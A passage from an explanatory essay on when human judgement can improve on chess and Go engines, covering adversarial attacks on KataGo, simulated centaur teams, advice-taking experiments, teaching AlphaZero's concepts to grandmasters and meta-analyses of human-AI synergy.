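The first two repairs worked against the attack they were built for. The defender from the nine rounds, for example, lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But slightly different rings defeated it, and the new attackers needed much less computing power than the defence had. More search stopped some of these attackers. One won 81 per cent of its games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Others kept winning at the highest setting. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether its developer has since fixed the problem.

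A program discovered the weakness, although people had been playing superhuman Go programs for years. But once people knew what to look for, they were better than the programs at recognising it. Online players found new kinds of ring position by themselves, and KataGo's developer added these to the training. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between the rings are subtle to humans and hardly change how difficult they are to defend against. But KataGo had to learn each version almost from the beginning, much as AlphaZero did with Penrose's puzzles.

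A person can learn to predict a program's errors without either of them changing in strength. For example, a Go expert could not have predicted KataGo's error until they had read about the ring attack.

### A better move, or only a wrong number?

In many of the positions in Zahavy and colleagues' set, a person would have no reason to override the engine's move. In one of them, White has only two legal moves, and both draw. AlphaZero's network first evaluated both as winning for White, but this mistake could not have led it to a worse move. The choice of move does matter in Penrose's original puzzle, where taking a rook would lose. The network gave every legal move in that position about the same weight, so a person who understood the position would choose better than the network's first guess, if the position ever came up.

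Edwards's games provide the best evidence that people have found better moves than engines in competitive chess. His move against Lobanov was probably better than his engine's first choice, and the engine's evaluation later supported it. He rejected the engines' move against Cruzado Duenas and won, which makes that game the strongest case for a human override, though the evidence of what the engines showed comes mostly from Edwards himself. It isn't clear that the engine got either the move or the evaluation wrong in his game against Osipov.

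Nakamura and the Go expert chose better moves than very strong programs, in real games and without assistance. But they were playing against the programs, so they could steer the game towards the kind of position the programs misjudged. A player who consults a program has to wait for such a position to arise. The opponent has no reason to create one unless they know the weakness too. Most of the player's decisions will therefore be in positions that the program handles well.

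None of these examples shows a person improving on a move by a chess engine from 2025 or 2026. The latest competitive win among them is from 2017, before Stockfish had a neural network. A newer example is most likely to involve a fortress, because Stockfish has more recently let a win become a draw by allowing one, and a deep search did not correct its evaluation. To save that half point, a person would have had to foresee the fortress while Stockfish could still prevent it.

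## Can a weaker player tell when the stronger one is wrong?

Someone who knows that engines misjudge certain positions may still fail to recognise one during a game. Recognising these positions takes a different skill from finding good moves. A club player might be unable to find the best move in a difficult ending but know, after hundreds of games with an engine, that it often goes wrong in endings of that type. Another player might find excellent moves and have no idea when to trust them over the engine's. An Elo rating doesn't directly measure this judgement, but the two amateurs who won the first big freestyle tournament considered knowing their engines' habits one of their strengths.

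### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein (2025), of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied the second skill separately by simulating a centaur. The simulated team consisted of two chess programs, Maia and Leela, and a selector. Maia is a neural network that learned to imitate human play, and the version they used was rated about 1900, the level of a strong club player. Leela learned only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead, so each suggested the move its network ranked highest.

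If Maia and Leela suggested the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, the selector chose between the two moves, or picked at random if it had no preference. It could not play a third move, so the team could do better than its members only if the selector chose well between their suggestions.

The opponent was Stockfish. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colours in 500 opening positions. In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and Stockfish 11 searched only to depth 1. The researchers compared these selectors:

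- The expert selector was a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluated both suggested moves and took the better one.
- The trained selector was a neural network that saw the position but not the suggested moves.
- The approximate oracle played out a continuation after each suggested move, using the opponent's own program for the replies, and chose the move with the better result.

| Who chose the moves | Points per game | Synergy |
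|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | |
| Expert selector, search depth 1 | 0.4775 | 0.078 |
| Expert selector, best result at greater depths | 0.501 | 0.1015 |
| Trained selector | 0.5435 | 0.144 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 | 0.3995 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing two styles of play was no help in itself.

To train the selector, Shoresh and Loewenstein recorded the positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed and played each one out from both suggested moves, with the current selector making the later choices. They trained the next version on the outcomes and repeated the process, so the selector learned which teammate tended to do better in which positions against this opponent. Its lead over the best expert selector is only about two standard errors if the games are independent, but its lead over the depth-1 expert is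 more secure.

### Why a much stronger selector chose little better

Playing alone at depth 15, the expert selector would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent. But searching deeper only raised the team's score from 0.4775 to at most 0.501. Part of the reason is that the selector can't help when both suggestions are bad. It also evaluates each suggestion as if a strong player would make the moves that follow, although those moves will come from Maia and Leela.

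Suppose that Maia suggests a sacrifice that wins if the team finds the next six moves, and Leela suggests a quiet move that keeps a small advantage. The expert chooses the sacrifice because it would find all six moves itself. But if the team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each move, it completes the attack only 26 per cent of the time, so the quiet move may well be better. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the "curse of knowledge", a term from economics for how experts struggle to allow for what others don't know.

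*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* reports the same effect with people. In its simulations, an AI that made a single move for a player helped more when it took into account how the player would continue than when it played Stockfish's choice. The difference was over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400.

The researchers then had 20 people play 600 games from positions in which their model predicted a difference of at least 20 percentage points. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for them than after Stockfish's, and the difference exceeded 35 percentage points for the weakest group. The strongest players did equally well with either. The researchers made the move before the players took over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the players would have accepted it.

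The problem should be smaller for someone who overrides a modern engine once and then follows it again, because the engine's assumption of strong play afterwards is roughly correct. In the same simulations, Stockfish's moves became more helpful than the alternative once the AI was making enough of the moves, which for 2400-rated players meant somewhat more than 5 per cent. Chess skill may therefore be more useful for choosing overrides than the result with two weak teammates suggests.

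### When one teammate is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened Stockfish too, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points against it. This is closer to a person working with an engine, since one teammate is clearly better and the selector has to find the cases where the weaker one has the better move.

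In the team whose players were closest in strength, both practical selectors led the team to score more than Leela alone. The expert did better than the trained selector this time, which fits the idea that an expert's evaluations become more useful as the teammates get stronger. Neither produced synergy in the two more unequal teams, but the approximate oracle did, even in the most unequal one.

The oracle chose the weaker teammate's move less often than the other selectors did, so its advantage seems to come from a few important decisions. It may choose the weaker teammate too rarely, because it assumes that the stronger one will play the rest of the game. Rare exceptions are hard to learn because a selector's training includes few examples of them. If Maia has the better move in one disagreement out of fifty, a selector that always picks Leela is right 98 per cent of the time.

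A person would also want a rule simple enough to use during a game. In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published tests in which machines were better at tactics and people at positional problems, especially ones involving pawns. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns in the choices made by the evenly matched team's trained selector, using 15 features such as material, pawn groups and the king's freedom to move. No single feature separated the positions well. The team was ahead by an average of about five and a half points of material when the selector preferred Maia and one point when it preferred Leela, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

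They also trained a selector that could only add up the features with fixed weights, and it chose the same teammate every time. A deep network given the same features scored 0.47, so the features do contain useful information, but only in combinations too complicated for anyone to work out at the board.

### How much the oracle's score proves

Nobody could use the oracle in a real game, because it needs a copy of the opponent's program to compute the opponent's replies. This also makes its score hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good moves each lead to a win 40 per cent of the time, independently of each other. A selector given both results in advance can win 64 per cent of the time. The oracle has a similar advantage whenever Maia and Leela disagree. Some of its 0.799 score must come from predicting the opponent's mistakes, and we can't tell how much comes from positions where Maia's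 move is objectively better than Leela's.

The practical selectors are better evidence that the teammates were good at different things, because they gained points without this information. But they gained points only when the teammates were fairly close in playing strength.

The experiment also included no real people. Maia predicts a little over half of human moves and shares some human habits, such as a preference for captures and checks, but it can't study a position for an hour or remember a similar game. Search corrects most of an engine's tactical errors, but Leela played without it. Stockfish was far below its full strength. We therefore can't infer from the scores how many points a person could add to a modern engine.

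The experiment supports the view that a much weaker player can have useful moves to contribute, but that these are few and hard to find. Neither great chess skill nor training on thousands of games was enough to find them in the more unequal teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein also think that a selector needs at least some knowledge of chess. Their evidence is that the trained selector's network gave more weight to pieces under attack than to other pieces, though nobody had taught it how the pieces move.

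### How players respond to advice

Tournament players are poor at deciding when to trust a stronger adviser, according to Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*. They tested 102 players in Lebanon, using human advisers instead of an engine. For each of 20 positions, players tried to choose the correct evaluation from four options, ranging from a large advantage for White to a large advantage for Black. The players then saw an adviser's answer and could change their own.

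For ten positions the adviser was an International Master rated 2335, who was right 75 per cent of the time. For the other ten it was a casual player who was right 15 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of the players knew which adviser they had. The rest knew only that either was equally likely. The table shows what players did when they disagreed with the adviser. (The remaining players switched to some other answer.)

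| Players | Adviser | Kept their own answer | Took the adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated half | Known to be strong | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Lower-rated half | Known to be weak | 78.8% | 14.0% |
| Lower-rated half | Unknown | 64.3% | 27.3% |
| Higher-rated half | Known to be strong | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Higher-rated half | Known to be weak | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Higher-rated half | Unknown | 79.7% | 15.3% |

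Players clearly took the adviser's strength into account when they knew it. When they didn't, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. Even players who knew they were disagreeing with the International Master kept their own answer about half the time. Rated players averaged 1490, about 850 points below him, which is roughly the gap between Carlsen and the best engines.

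The paper doesn't report how often these rejections were right, but its averages allow a rough upper limit. Before seeing his advice, the lower-rated half were right in 33 per cent of positions, and they gave the same answer as the master in about 33 per cent. These figures can only be equal if, for every position where the player alone was right, there was another where both made the same mistake. The master was wrong in 25 per cent of positions, so the player alone was right in at most about 12 per cent. Players rejected his answer in about 31 per cent of positions. So at most about 40 per cent of their rejections were right, even if they never gave up a correct answer. The limit for the higher-rated half is about the same. (The accuracy figures include players who didn't know who the adviser was, so the true limit could be somewhat different.)

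An earlier version of the paper, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), estimates how much players lost by rejecting advice. It compares their results with those they would have had by following the adviser whenever the adviser's overall accuracy was higher than their own. With an adviser they knew to be strong, the lower-rated half would have gained 27.7 percentage points by using this rule, and the higher-rated half 21.1. The higher-rated players had less to gain, but they didn't reject advice less often. Players who said they liked to be in control were also more likely to keep their answers, so some of them may have been acting on that preference more than on their judgement of the position.

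*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tests overrides more directly, by having people choose moves. The researchers gave 100 people who knew the rules of chess 30 puzzles each. Participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made their final choice. A good suggestion was Stockfish's first choice, and a bad one was its seventh, which always left the player at a disadvantage. The share of good suggestions was 80 per cent for some puzzles and 20 per cent for the others. The article describes the data without analysing them, and it doesn't give the participants' ratings or count how many of their rejections were right.

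That count would be hard to apply to real engines anyway, because it depends on how often the advice is bad. Suppose a player rejects half of all bad suggestions and only 5 per cent of good ones.

| Share of suggestions that are bad | Bad suggestions rejected, per 1,000 | Good suggestions rejected, per 1,000 | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 71% |
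| 2% | 10 | 49 | 17% |

The player's judgement is the same in every row, but it looks excellent in the experiment and would do harm with an engine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. An engine's real mistakes are probably also harder to spot than its seventh choice in a puzzle with a forced mate.

### Alerts, confidence and explanations

Chess players can benefit from being told when to think harder. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, describes its authors' experiment, in which about 300 players from 55 countries played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, the alerts gave more than 70 per cent of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players benefited less from them.

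This suggests that experts often can find a good move but don't notice when they need to look for one. Players who were shown the best move also played worse on the moves that followed, and one admitted to getting lazy and trusting the AI without calculating. A player who has stopped calculating is unlikely to notice an engine's mistake. The alerts came from a program that had already calculated the best move, but a player deciding whether to override the strongest engine available has no similar warning when it is wrong.

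A player's confidence in a machine is an unreliable guide to whether the machine is wrong. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes eight players, rated from 400 to 2200, who shared control of each move with a version of Maia rated 1500. One partner chose which type of piece to move and the other chose the move. Yang didn't tell the players how strong Maia was. Both novices and advanced players distrusted it, although it was far stronger than the weakest of them. Those who won their game trusted it more. Some players took its unexpected moves as a sign of superior insight, while others were annoyed that it had disrupted their plans. Eight players are too few to establish a pattern, but one good or bad result could plausibly mislead someone about how much to trust a partner.

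Using advice may also make people more confident in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) studied people writing plans and found that heavier reliance on the AI's advice was associated with larger increases in their confidence in both the AI and themselves. A player who has won many games by following an engine could similarly come to overrate their own ability to correct it.

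The players in these chess experiments saw a move, an alert or an evaluation, but never the reasons for it. Some of Yang's players complained about the lack of feedback from Maia. An explanation might help a player notice that an engine has missed something, though a convincing explanation of a bad move could make the error harder to notice.

It would also help if the engine could indicate when its analysis is unreliable. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that researchers have studied this ability much less in chess programs than in people, and suggest comparing a program's confidence with the quality of its decisions. They think a strong adviser that can't recognise when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. An engine's evaluation doesn't always provide that warning. Stockfish, for example, misjudged Leela's fortress for a long time.

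## What can human chess expertise still do?

Anyone with an engine on their phone has little use for an expert's opinion about a single move. But players in ordinary tournaments are not allowed to consult an engine during the game, so they still have to find good moves themselves. Before the game they can direct an engine's analysis of the openings, and at the board they can choose moves that a particular opponent will find difficult. Experts also explain and teach the game.

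### Preparing an opening

Openings branch too quickly for an engine to search every line deeply. Suppose White wants to be ready for three plausible replies at each of Black's next eight moves. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561 lines, and at five minutes each the engine would need almost 23 days. If White knows the opening and the opponent well enough to rule out one of the three replies each time, only 2⁸, or 256, lines remain, and the engine finishes in about 21 hours.

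The player then has to remember the analysis and play on alone when it ends. A line at +0.3 with a simple plan may therefore be more useful than one at +0.5 that requires five difficult moves in a row. Choosing the first line overrides the engine only technically, because the player may agree with both evaluations.

A person can also suggest an idea that the engine would not have searched deeply, as Edwards did with his bishop sacrifice against Lobanov.

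Databases already supply much of the information for this work, so it is uncertain how much of it needs a strong player. Judging which positions you will handle well on your own is harder to delegate, because the answer depends on you.

### Choosing a move for one opponent

Engines look for the best move against the best reply, while a tournament player wants to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference in aims is one reason why people and AlphaZero play differently.

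Suppose that the engine's move has an expected score of 0.60. The player is considering a trickier move, which scores 0.50 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.85 otherwise. If the opponent finds it with probability p, the trickier move has an expected score of

0.50p + 0.85(1 − p) = 0.85 − 0.35p

and this is more than 0.60 whenever p is below about 71 per cent. Against someone who would find the reply half the time, the trickier move scores 0.675. Against a correspondence player with an engine it scores 0.50, so the same choice throws away a tenth of a point.

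The player has to estimate p and can easily be too optimistic. If p is really 80 per cent, the trickier move scores 0.57, which is worse than the engine's move. Knowing the opponent and having made similar mistakes both help with the estimate.

But programs can do some of this too. Maia already predicts the moves of players at a given level, and the system that chose single moves for human players made much the same prediction about the mistakes those players would make later. A similar program trained on one opponent's games could estimate p. The person at the board would still know things missing from the game records, such as that the opponent has just spent 40 minutes on a move and looks unhappy.

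### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a continuation that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺(t) be the list of numbers inside one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) the list for a rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

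v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. They wanted most of the weights to be zero, so that v would capture one idea and little else. Some concepts work in the opposite direction, because a plan can also succeed by preventing something.

This method produces many useless concepts, so the researchers filtered them in several ways. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late. They then tried to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. A concept passed only if the student, after training on some examples, did better on others that it hadn't seen. This stage removed 97.6 per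 cent of the concepts.

A novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could. The test can't distinguish an idea that grandmasters don't know from one they know but seldom get to play.

One surviving example shows how subtle these ideas are. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move, putting White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but would be losing after the same sacrifice if the pawn weren't on h6.

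Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages and never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
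|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth only slightly. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small. If the concepts are independent, the mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors. This is still reasonable evidence of improvement, but it comes from only four people.

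What the grandmasters learned is less clear, because no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles between the two tests. The grandmasters may have realised that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves, an explanation raised in the paper. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that the grandmasters went on to play better games.

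Ciancarini and Pareschi use the study to illustrate what they call "diachronic coupling", in which the machine contributes first and the person later decides without it, so the person has no recommendation to override. Most tournament players also benefit from engines this way.

### Do people play better after learning from machines?

Go provides more evidence, because people had no superhuman program to learn from until 2016 and professional games go back centuries. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move's winning chances with those of the program's alternatives. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously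 unrecorded moves, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. A related study, summarised by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) in *Computers and chess masters*, provides stronger evidence. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players who had access did.

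The "novelty" may come from people copying the machines rather than becoming more inventive. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a Go program, and proposes copying as an explanation. A copied move is new to the human record the first time someone plays it, and it scores well when another strong program grades it. Shin and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with much imitation, although copying a move in the right position may take some understanding.

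Later research suggests that the burst of new openings was brief. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. The arrival of superhuman programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in openings, and the variety of openings has recently declined. This decline is consistent with more novelty at first, since a new opening would reduce variety if, for example, half of all professionals adopted it. Beheim also links the decline to a change in who plays whom, as many small groups of players have merged into a few large ones.

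*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses the program KataGo to estimate how much control of one area of the board depends on what happens in the others. In games up to 2026, professionals sustain more closely connected positions than they did before AI, and in this respect their games have become more like those of engines. Copied openings can't easily explain a change across the whole board. Beginners' positions are even more connected because they have so many local fights, so more connection doesn't necessarily mean better play.

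Chess shows no such jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021, including the top 20 and a group of the best young players. The quality of their moves mostly rose steadily for four decades. Only the youngest of the top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet became widely available. Neural-network engines had not significantly changed the best players' results by the end of the data. (The paper's background section describes two periods of marked improvement, but its abstract reports none for elite players in general.)

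In 2019 Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player in style. He may have been right about his style even if the average quality of elite moves hardly changed. Chess professionals had been learning from strong engines for about twenty years by then, whereas the Go programs of 2016 and 2017 were the first that could teach Go professionals much.

### Who explains the moves?

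For a given move, a chess engine provides a number and a sequence of moves, while human teachers explain the move with general ideas that also apply to other positions. Ciancarini and Pareschi trace this approach to Wilhelm Steinitz, who proposed in 1889 that players should reason by analogy between positions. Aron Nimzowitsch later gave players terms for many such ideas, including the blockade and prophylaxis, which means preventing the opponent's plan before it starts. Human writers have also explained AlphaZero's play this way in the book *Game Changer* (2019), which collects its games and describes their themes.

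Coaching may not stay a human job either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that superhuman models can now explain their moves in English. Schut and colleagues' method also automated part of a coach's work by using a machine student to find out which ideas were teachable.

A fluent explanation of a program's move can be wrong, or it can be correct about the position but unrelated to how the program chose the move. Of the 84 groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed, nine deal with explanation, six test whether the explanations are correct or useful, and only five test whether they reflect the reasoning behind the decision. Human explanations can fail in the same ways. For example, a grandmaster may choose a move by instinct and think of the reason afterwards.

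A good explanation for a chess pupil is true of the current position and helps the pupil in the next one. A coach can use an engine to check whether an explanation is true, and knows from experience what the pupil can use. A language model connected to an engine might eventually do both, but its success would have to be measured by the pupil's later results.

### Two views of understanding

People often say that engines calculate while grandmasters understand. Whether that is true depends on what understanding is.

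On one view, a player shows understanding by reliably choosing the right moves. Engines choose better moves than people in most positions, so by this standard they understand chess better, and someone who explains the game beautifully but keeps losing understands it less well. On the other view, understanding means grasping reasons that you can state and apply to new cases. A person could then understand more than an engine while playing worse.

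The simple fortress with White's extra bishop seems to favour the second view. A person can explain that it is a draw because the bishop has nothing to attack, and the same reason applies to nine such bishops. From that reason, the person can also tell what would have to change, since a knight in place of the bishop could attack the pawns. By contrast, AlphaZero's training on similar positions carried over poorly to Penrose's puzzles.

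A supporter of the first view can reply that the engine simply chooses badly in this type of position. It understands fortresses less well than the person does, but nearly everything else better. A person who can explain fortresses may still let an opponent build one, as Petrosian did against Hazai.

Evidence from inside Leela complicates the second view. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network on its own, without the search program that normally surrounds it. They used tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves, and found three kinds of evidence that the network looks ahead:

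- Changing the network's internal activity on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the move it chose now.
- Some parts of the network carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves.
- A simple program that read the network's internal activity could recover the best move two turns ahead.

The first finding matters most here because it shows that the network used information about a later move in these puzzles, rather than just containing it. Interfering with that information changed the network's choice. Its present move therefore depended partly on the later one, much as it does for a person who says "I gave up the rook because it leads to mate."

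Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly how the network does this, and they examined only one line of play at a time. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. The look-ahead still may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles in which the network appears to find the solution partway through its computation and then drop it, because learned preferences override the look-ahead. People do something similar when they see a sacrifice but play the natural move out of habit.

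None of this matters on the first view, because a giant table of moves would understand just as much if it always gave the same answers. It does matter on the second view, but Leela meets only half of that definition, since it uses something like a reason, in positions it need not have seen before, but can't state it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) similarly identified many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game and can't express those concepts in words.

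Stating a reason and applying it to new cases are therefore separate abilities. Among humans, the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study did better on unseen puzzles without anyone telling them what the concept was. Even the researchers weren't sure what the concept's examples had in common.

The ability that matters seems to depend on the task. A teacher needs to state reasons, while a correspondence player choosing a move mostly needs reliability, so the engine's record matters more than any explanation. A reason that a player can state can still justify overriding the engine if it identifies something the engine's evaluation leaves out, such as a fortress, and leads to a better move.

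### Does the useful role keep moving?

Ciancarini and Pareschi's idea of a moving boundary implies that as machines improve, old kinds of human help lose their value and new ones can appear. In early Advanced Chess, the human was supposed to supply strategy while the engine checked tactics, but managing the programs later mattered more than chess skill. By the same argument, choosing between programs should eventually lose its value too.

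The first half of this claim is easy to test. Researchers could give the same players a series of increasingly strong engines while keeping their role, hardware and openings the same. If the players' overrides helped just as much with an engine several hundred Elo points stronger, that would count against the claim. Centaurs lost their lead between 2014 and 2017, which is consistent with the claim, but the entrants, computers and openings also changed.

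Progress can move the boundary in either direction. Once Go players knew about the ring attack, they could see dangers that KataGo missed. This is consistent with Ciancarini and Pareschi's account, in which the boundary also depends on human abilities.

The second half, that new ways of contributing appear, is much harder to refute because it is worded only as a possibility, with a contribution that "can migrate" and new forms that "may" emerge. If people stop improving the moves, a defender can say that they now direct the analysis. If that stops helping, the defender can say that they choose the programs, and after that, that they set the goals. No test that counts game results can rule out the last role, since somebody has to decide that winning is the aim.

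To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to name the next useful human role before seeing the results. They might predict that a person who steers Stockfish's analysis in unbalanced openings will outscore the same engine running on its own. If the two scored equally over a thousand or more games, the prediction would have failed, or the benefit would be very small. One failure would show only that they had picked the wrong role. But if every role they named failed this way, it would be more reasonable to conclude that people no longer add anything to engine play than that their contribution had moved again.

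## Do overrides make results worse outside chess?

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before chess engines were strong. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas predicted such things as whether students would do well in training or prisoners would reoffend. The experts weighed the evidence in their heads, while the formulas combined a few numbers. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

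Meehl also described a case in which any sensible person would ignore the formula. An equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Psychologists call it a broken-leg case when a person knows a decisive fact that the machine or formula leaves out.

Few facts are that decisive. The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go out. Suppose he looks tired, which he does twice as often on evenings when he stays in as when he goes out. By Bayes' rule the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, so he still has an 82 per cent chance of going. Anyone who overrides the formula on this evidence will usually be wrong, even though the evidence is real and the formula doesn't include it.

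Chess positions offer no broken-leg cases, because the player and the engine both see the whole board. (A player may know that the opponent is tired, but that is a fact about the opponent.) A person who recognises a fortress understands the position better than the engine does but has no extra information about it. The chess results could therefore understate how useful people are in fields such as medicine, where a doctor can notice something that isn't in the patient's record.

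### Is the team better than the machine alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could calculate both augmentation, the gain over the person, and synergy, the gain over whichever was better alone. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all. To put them on one scale, the researchers used

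g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. A g of −0.5 means that the team scored half a standard deviation below the comparison.

Average augmentation was 0.64, so the AI clearly helped people. But average synergy was −0.23, and it depended heavily on who was better alone.

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
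|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as a chess player does, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

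One study in the review used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for two of those tasks. The last two columns show how often only the human or only the AI would be right if their errors were independent.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Only human right | Only AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 15% | 33% |
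| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 22% | 14% |

With the hotel reviews, someone who always picked the right side in a disagreement would have raised the score to 88 per cent. When a participant and the AI disagreed, the AI was right only about twice as often as the participant, compared with 33 times as often in the invented chess example, so fairly modest evidence would have justified an override. The participants still did four percentage points worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it.

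Another reason may be that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. If they lean towards their own opinions, the team will score close to what the human would score alone. When the AI is better, the team will then do worse than the AI alone, but when the human is better, the team starts from the higher score and can improve on it with good advice.

Results vary widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular partnership will do. Small experiments also slightly underestimate synergy, because even when a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance, and the team is compared with that higher score.

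Most of the AI in these experiments classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. The same researchers have since reviewed the newer systems in a preprint, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier review. Average augmentation was 0.53, and average synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

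The synergy figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. But the result agrees with the earlier one, which people obtained by conventional methods from different studies.

Both reviews found some sign that teams do better when the person and the AI handle separate parts of a task. The 2024 review had only four such comparisons, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with significantly better synergy, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. This fits the distinction in chess between guiding an engine's analysis and replacing its move.

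### Sales forecasts: checking both answers

These experiments measure the whole partnership, so they don't isolate overrides any better than the freestyle tournaments did. Companies that forecast their sales provide more direct evidence. A program predicts demand from past sales, a manager may change the number, and the company later finds out which was closer. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example in which the program predicts 600 units, the manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, so the override increases the error from 20 units to 70.

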